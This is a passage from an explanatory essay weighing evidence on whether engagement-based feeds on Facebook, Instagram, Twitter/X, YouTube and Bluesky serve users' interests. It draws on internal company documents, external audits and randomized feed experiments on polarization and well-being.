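The benefit to users was much harder to find. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a randomly chosen holdout group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that general well-being did not differ between the two groups, although improving it was the announced purpose of the new ranking. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

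Publishers adapted too. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was going viral. One example was a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic. But a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments got more clicks, and saw the same problem at thirteen other publishers. A Polish political party told Facebook that the change had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This was the party's own estimate, and politicians may have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their attacks.

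If publishers did respond this way, an ordinary A/B test would have missed much of the effect, because a change in what publishers write reaches both groups of users.

### What Facebook would trade for a repair

Part of the MSI formula promoted posts predicted to get comments and shares as they were repeatedly reshared. Facebook's data scientists found that reducing this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and the company made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed applying it more widely. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

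This is probably the best documentary evidence for entrenchment at Facebook. The company had introduced MSI as a stand-in for users' well-being, and two years later it would not accept a substantial fall in MSI to reduce content that its staff considered harmful. There was also a practical case for the wider change. In an undated planning document, Facebook staff noted that the software for identifying political posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk. They proposed a test in those countries and planned to judge it by its effects on growth as well as on misinformation.

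Facebook went further in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. Facebook made the change about three years after the first internal warnings, and after it had faced heavy criticism over the attack on the US Capitol.

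The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that Facebook had given emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. Its headline suggested that the company had singled out anger, but the Cato Institute replied that "love" had the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* also criticized the Post's presentation. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points and decided in 2020 to cut it to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5 and, according to a document quoted by Metz, consulted the communications department about which figure would be "more externally defendable". So public image affected the choice, but the original weight doesn't show that Facebook set out to make people angry.

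### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts get closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with them more, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. Goodrow denies that this holds for YouTube, where videos claiming that the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than those that say it is round. Both could be right about their own platforms. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that higher-quality content tended to get less engagement, and some had found that this pattern was stronger for politics and health.

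*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a remedy Facebook tested in 2020. The company asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad, and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. In its summary, the team wrote that the results were good except for this fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but each by less. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

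A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, but the summary mentions no other fault in the first version.

The test is weaker evidence about users' interests, because a person can enjoy a post and still think the world would be better without it. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a claim by former employees that Facebook chose this wording because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Roose and colleagues don't report how much sessions fell or how long the test ran. The length matters because early results reversed in several other tests.

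### Early losses that become gains

Facebook's long test on notifications, mentioned earlier, is one of these. The company sent some users only the few notifications that it expected them to rate most highly. Its data scientists explained in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that this eventually raised satisfaction as well as use. Cunningham and colleagues collect two similar results:

| Test | Early result | Later result |
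|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends some users far fewer notifications | They use Facebook less | They use it more after a year |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for a random group | Posts viewed are up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity is lower after two years |

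These three cases are the best evidence on the companies' side. In each, the version that seems better for users also led to more use in the long run, as Zuckerberg's account of the business predicts. They also suggest that a company might miss this by deciding too soon, since a team that decided after two weeks would probably have rejected the first two changes and welcomed the third. The stronger "bad for the world" demotion might therefore have eventually made up for the use it lost, and Facebook may have dropped it too early.

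Meta, formerly Facebook, has continued in this direction with Instagram. Meta (2022) reported that it had sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, by choosing those most likely to change what a user did. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports fewer and more varied notifications with higher engagement rates. Both posts are about notifications that the company could drop with no apparent loss. By contrast, an internal message in the Mississippi selection suggests using teenagers' "higher tolerance" for notifications to push retention and engagement.

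Other signals helped in shorter tests. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell 8 to 10%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their surveys predicted whether users would keep coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, so the claim that surveys improve retention rests mostly on what platform employees say.

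Engagement-based ranking may also give people some of what they want. In 2018 Facebook switched off its ranking for a small percentage of users. They engaged less and hid 50% more posts, according to an internal report quoted in *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money*. Facebook earned more from them because they scrolled past more advertisements. If Facebook had cared only about short-term advertising revenue, it might have left the ranking off.

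Retention is still a proxy, though a better one than clicks. Optimizing for it corrects a feed that annoys people until they leave, but not one that they keep opening and wish they didn't. To fix the second problem, a company would have to optimize for something like well-being, and even a company with good intentions would have trouble doing that because the measurements are too crude. Even large changes to ranking typically move broad measures of well-being or attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure across people). A Facebook document described the company's sentiment metrics as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

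### Project Mercury and research on teenagers

Meta also studied what happens when people stop using Facebook altogether. Its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on this research, called Project Mercury, which began in 2019. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts that are suing several platforms, made the result public in November 2025.

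The brief alleges that Meta then stopped the work, did not publish it, and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were bad and kept it quiet.

Meta replies that the study's method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said the study was a pilot designed to overcome such expectation effects, and that Meta ended it because the design failed (LegalReader.com, *Lawsuit*, 2025).

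The objection is serious, because nobody can give participants a placebo version of Facebook. But Stone goes too far in saying that the result shows nothing about the actual effect of using the platform, since expectations might explain all of the improvement or only some of it. News reports of the brief give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. A published study by outside academics and Meta researchers suggests that the effect may have been small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook. Mercury also can't isolate the effect of the ranking, because people who leave Facebook give up their groups, their friends' news and everything else on it.

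Meta's research on teenagers bears more directly on divergence. A presentation from May 2020, included in the Mississippi selection, states that teenagers are "unhappy with the amount of time they spend on our app" and find it hard to stop. This is evidence that they wanted more self-control, though the published extract doesn't give the share of teenagers who felt this way. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports a stronger allegation from the school districts' brief, that Meta knew optimizing for teenagers' engagement showed them more harmful content and did it anyway. Stone said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes".

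Internal figures on hiding likes help interpret the low take-up of protective settings that came up in Mosseri's testimony. Only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when the company hid them by default. Low take-up is therefore weak evidence of how many people would accept a protection. Still, the other 65% turned the likes back on, so most users seemed to want them. In an internal Instagram study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on general well-being.

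More documents that came out in October 2026 show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. They also record a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to declining mental health. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, warns against reading too much into the plan. One executive hoped that the statistician Andrew Gelman would write a critical piece, but Gelman says that nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. Heer adds that Haidt's research might be weaker than Haidt believes, whatever Meta planned.

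## Audits comparing feeds with what users say they want

Outside researchers can audit a feed without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. They record what the algorithm shows a person and what a simpler baseline feed would have shown the same person at about the same time. Both sets of posts are then rated by the user or by a classifier, which is software that labels posts. The user knows whether a post made them angry and whether they want more like it. A classifier can rate far more posts. The difference between the ratings for the two feeds is an estimate of the algorithm's effect.

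A gap between a feed and what users say they want can mean different things depending on the baseline. A researcher who finds many angry posts in an algorithmic feed can't tell from that feed alone whether the user simply follows angry people. Comparing it with a chronological feed from the accounts the user follows controls for this. But the user might also prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to select them. To rule that out, the researcher has to ask the user about individual posts.

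### Twitter's choices against the newest tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each person, and hid them from view while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

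The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD):

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile towards their authors' political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The researchers got a similar pattern when they had GPT-4, rather than readers, label the tweets.

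Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's choices would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers were a little happier (by 0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to divergence. It shows that users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall to the chronological feed, presumably because its non-political picks were good enough to outweigh the political ones. But this is a tiny improvement over sorting tweets by time for a system that has so much data about each user. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So engagement seems to have been a weak proxy for what users said they wanted in general, and a misleading one for politics.

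The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person wanted most of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Twitter's ranking had shown people more of their opponents, with 16% of the political tweets it chose coming from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, and ranking by stated preference would have reversed this.

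The trade-off may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and people didn't see more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

### Posts at odds with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked the 715 X users mentioned earlier about their values instead of about particular posts. In September and October 2024, the users rated themselves on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers estimated which values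 made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

They compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the posts favoured them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
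| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, and the algorithm then tends to pick out the posts that share them less. Across all users the correlation for amplified posts was weak (−0.15), and the pattern appeared mainly among Democrats. For Republicans the correlation was close to zero, and slightly positive (0.04) in a second study, while for Democrats it was −0.20.

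The algorithm tended to promote posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. The paper appears to compare every user with the same estimate of what the algorithm promotes. If so, a negative correlation means that the algorithm's usual choices don't suit a user, rather than that it has learned to show that user things they object to.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm may then show them more such posts, since X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. But only about 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies in the data (6.8%) were replies, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with. That claim is broader than the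 paper's findings, because likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the explanation some support after the study came out. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait", and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that a change made the previous month had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving predicted replies a fifteenfold boost on friends' posts. The post gave no data for this. If it's right, the misalignment came largely from one adjustable part of the formula, and the audit describes a feed that X has since changed.

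Several of the same researchers built sliders that let people choose which values their feed should favour. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that the resulting order of posts had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the engagement-based order, so the two were nearly unrelated but not opposed. People could recognize the effect of a single slider 72.6% of the time and of several sliders 61.5% of the time, so a list of abstract values may be an imprecise guide to which posts someone wants to see.

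### YouTube and extreme videos

Most audits of YouTube have tested the more dramatic claim that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" towards extremism. Early research tended to support this. *Systematic review*, a survey of studies on YouTube and problematic content, found that six of the seven studies on extremism implicated the recommender system. But many early audits used accounts with no viewing history, so they couldn't show what YouTube recommends to people who have one.

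*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. Each puppet built a viewing history by watching 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for up to twenty videos. The recommendations became slightly more extreme, but the shifts were too small to count as a rabbit hole. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average video shown to the most left-wing puppets moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and for the most right-wing ones it moved from +0.77 to +0.79.

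A small average can hide rare recommendations that matter. Conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. None of the sock-puppet accounts had watched these channels in training, but about 36% came across at least one such recommendation, as did 32% of those trained on centrist videos.

The puppets accepted every recommendation, which real people don't do. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulates both behaviors. Simulated users who blindly follow recommendations are led to niche content, but those who choose according to their tastes mostly skip it and watch less extreme content than they would have without a recommender.

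Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used real viewing as the baseline. They selected 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation, one a random recommendation from the sidebar and one a random recommendation from the homepage.

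On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, when a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

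Studies of actual viewers also suggest that demand helps drive the viewing of extremist videos. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked 1,181 people in 2020 and found that a small group high in gender and racial resentment accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. Nyhan doesn't think this absolves YouTube, which he said in Dartmouth's announcement of the study is "hosting it for free and funneling it to subscribers".

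Audits disagree about whether YouTube favours one side. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, found a left-wing one. I would put little weight on either claim, but the finding that recommendations don't push the average viewer far towards extremes looks fairly solid for the period since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm. These audits can't test whether the earlier algorithm pushed viewers that far.

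We also learn little from these audits about whether YouTube serves its users' interests. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measure a person's preference by how much more partisan their viewing was than the bots' viewing. But the person had also been choosing from YouTube's recommendations, which account for over 70% of viewing, according to a figure Haroon and colleagues cite. Someone who kept watching far-right videos and wished they could stop would count as having a strong preference for them. A measure of partisanship would also miss someone who meant to watch one video but spent the evening watching nonpartisan ones.

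*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) compared several ways to remove unwanted YouTube recommendations and found that the "Not interested" button worked best, but that few people use it.

### Whether to believe what people say

The main objection to the Twitter and X audits is that, as noted above, people may describe who they would like to be when they state their preferences. Someone who asks for calm, accurate news may click on a scandal a minute later. On this view, clicks are better evidence of what users want, and the audits found that users differ from their self-image, not that feeds fail to match what users want. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers for similar reasons.

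The objection is strongest against general questions. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans and found the opinion stated in its title. People can easily hold that opinion without wanting to change their own feeds. The same doubt applies to statements about basic values, such as those in the study by Epstein and colleagues.

The objection that people answer surveys to look good is weaker against the audit by Milli and colleagues, which asked about specific tweets. Participants trying to look good would probably have asked for a balanced feed with less hostility toward both sides. Instead, they rejected tweets from the other political side and kept tweets attacking it. Because those answers are unflattering, it is more believable that participants also meant it when they rejected the political tweets Twitter had picked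 for them.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure on participants to look good. The participants, aged 19 to 24, first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. In interviews, they also designed a feed for an imaginary young person, so that they weren't describing themselves. Randomly ordered feeds were closer to a feed ranked by overall engagement than these feeds were.

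This is weak evidence that the gap is common, because the study had only 20 participants and the researchers had excluded people who showed no gap. People may also choose a healthier feed for an imaginary user than they want for themselves. The participants did choose a politically mixed feed for the imaginary user, unlike the people in the Twitter study, who were rating tweets from their own feeds.

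I think a better reply is that different kinds of behaviour also suggest different preferences. In the X data, follows, likes and reposts all agree with people's stated values, but replies don't. Anyone who says that behaviour is the truer guide has to say which behaviour, and why an angry reply should reveal more about what somebody wants than their decision to follow an account. Some of these actions are themselves for show, since reposts are public and people may repost what they want others to think they care about.

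*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The extra enjoyment counts in favour of using clicks to guide recommendations, since enjoyment is part of what is good for people. But the lower willingness to pay or return is a problem for the view that only clicks show what people really want, because markets are supposed to measure that through payment and repeat use.

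The audits support a limited version of the claim that engagement-based feeds diverge from what users say they want. Twitter's engagement-based ranking did somewhat poorly at choosing political posts that users wanted, but it seems to have done reasonably well with other posts.

An audit can't show that people would be better off with a different feed. Participants judge posts one at a time while answering a survey, and someone can dislike a post but later be glad they saw it. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because people often find accounts to follow through the algorithmic feed. People who adapt their posts to what the algorithm promotes change both feeds, so an audit can miss this effect, just as Facebook's A/B tests could. To find out whether a different feed is better for people, researchers have to give them one and see how they fare over time.

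## Experiments that change the feed

Most experiments that give a random group of people a different feed have concerned politics. They most often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

Polarization is more relevant to whether feeds do harm, including to people who don't use them, than to whether they serve users' interests. It isn't one of the four measures of those interests because someone may be content to despise the other party. But several of the experiments also measured well-being or asked people about their experiences on the platform. Most measured engagement too, which gives some idea of what a platform would lose by ranking differently.

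### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta worked with academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, starting in late September (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, one of their hypotheses was that this would reduce polarization over political issues.

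The change substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms and had a large effect on what they saw. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but also more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

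Other experiments in the collaboration limited reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None of these changed polarization either, even though conservatives and liberals on the two platforms often read different political news, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists as a common misperception the idea that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

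In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that the comparison group in the chronological feed experiment didn't have Facebook's normal algorithm. During the experiment, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. The temporary changes might therefore explain a good part of the difference between the two feeds.

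This criticism mainly weakens the idea that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. Its effect on the polarization result is less clear. The emergency measures may have made the algorithmic feed less polarizing than usual, and so hidden a benefit of the chronological feed. But the drop in untrustworthy news began nearly six weeks into the thirteen-week experiment, and the public doesn't know when Meta made most of the changes or what each one did.

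The measures didn't last, and Bagchi and colleagues cite some Facebook employees who claimed that the company withdrew them for the sake of growth. If they are right, Facebook gave up a ranking that it considered better for users in an emergency, and did so for a reason similar to its reason for protecting MSI.

### Turning the algorithm on and off at X

Everyone who switched to a chronological feed in the Meta experiment had already been using the algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023, they recruited X users in the United States, 76% of whom were using the algorithmic feed and 24% of whom had chosen the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.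 4,965 people completed the study, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table shows the effect of each switch, compared with staying put, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
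| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two figures for turning the algorithm on are statistically significant. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents.

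Gauthier and colleagues explain that X's algorithm may have a political effect that the results in the right-hand column don't show. Suppose the algorithm shows someone a post by a conservative activist, and they follow the activist. If researchers later move this person to a chronological feed, the activist's posts will keep arriving, because that feed shows posts from everyone the person follows. People in the comparison group have also been following accounts that the algorithm showed them. Both groups still have whatever effect the algorithm had on them in the past, so comparing them can't detect it.

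The data fit this explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer from news organizations, than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a small group who installed a browser extension.

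A lack of participants can't explain the difference between the two columns, since the groups that tested turning the algorithm off had about three times as many people. But people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may differ from those who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

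The accounts people kept following after the algorithm was turned off might also explain why the Meta experiment found no change in political attitudes, though nobody has shown this by turning the algorithm on for Facebook users who had been without it. They are a weaker explanation for the result on affective polarization, because polarization didn't change in either direction at X.

The most relevant result for users' interests may be that the algorithm raised engagement without making people measurably happier or unhappier. The participants' answers about their lives would not have supported a company that took the extra use as evidence of extra value, or someone who believed that the algorithm was making users miserable.

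### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what people normally saw.

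For the first three days, everyone had their usual feed. For the next seven, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants, who then saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra flagged posts, which increased exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both figures have wide margins of error, and the true increase in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 when hostile posts moved down, and both rose by similar amounts when there were more of them. In a survey after the experiment, the researchers no longer detected any difference in emotions. Nearly three quarters of participants said they hadn't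 noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The experiment lasted only ten days and took place at an unusually tense time. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* notes that it followed Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and an attempt to assassinate Trump.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported that the change had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and thought that any effect was probably small. *Science* published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the final version found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked slightly fewer posts.

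### Five rankings for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. They altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used these sites on a computer, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

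- One ranking moved posts and comments up the feed if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and expressions of moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected average supporters of both parties to find valuable.
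- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. All five estimates were reductions, but only those for the ranking that moved outrage and insults down (0.042 SD) and the ranking that added news (0.044 SD) were statistically significant on their own. The researchers didn't have enough data to tell which of the five worked best.

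The effects on use were small. On average, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit, and 19 seconds more on X. But the ranking designed to appeal to both parties reduced time on X.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers had asked whether, on each site in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something or seen content they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both kinds added posts from unfamiliar accounts, which may have displaced posts that people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand,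 and that more news about the other party may be "kind of a downer".

The ranking that moved outrage and insults down reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experience, and it only reordered what was already in the feed. Of the five, it is probably the most promising for a platform to copy.

The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. The result on violence matters because people often worry that affective polarization leads to violence or weakens democracy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars have found little evidence for such a link.

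Two features of the study call for some caution. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout didn't differ noticeably between the groups, so it probably didn't create the effect, but the people who remained may be unlike most users. The researchers also registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, chance alone will quite often produce a statistically significant result. The effect on polarization was significant, but closer to the threshold than the changes in reported experience and in time spent on X. Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect, which makes this one more credible.

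Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings. They couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use happens. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing material. Politicians and journalists might write differently if conciliatory posts reached more people, which seems plausible given how publishers reacted to Facebook's MSI. But people who write for an audience would also look for ways to get a classifier to rate partisan posts as conciliatory, and no experiment on a small fraction of users can show how well they would succeed.

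### Quieter accounts and hidden posts

William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and colleagues tested three feeds they had built on Bluesky, a competitor to X that allows custom feeds. They gave each of 2,000 American users one of the feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first was chronological, the second imitated the engagement-based ranking of the large platforms, and the third reduced the influence of the few extreme users who post a great deal.

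Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed contained much more political content and moral outrage than the chronological one, about 37% more before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People with this feed came to think that others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party, but how much they posted, liked or shared didn't differ significantly from the other groups. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or outraged posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). A few very active people supply most of the reactions, and a ranking that counts reactions then shows the posts to everyone else.

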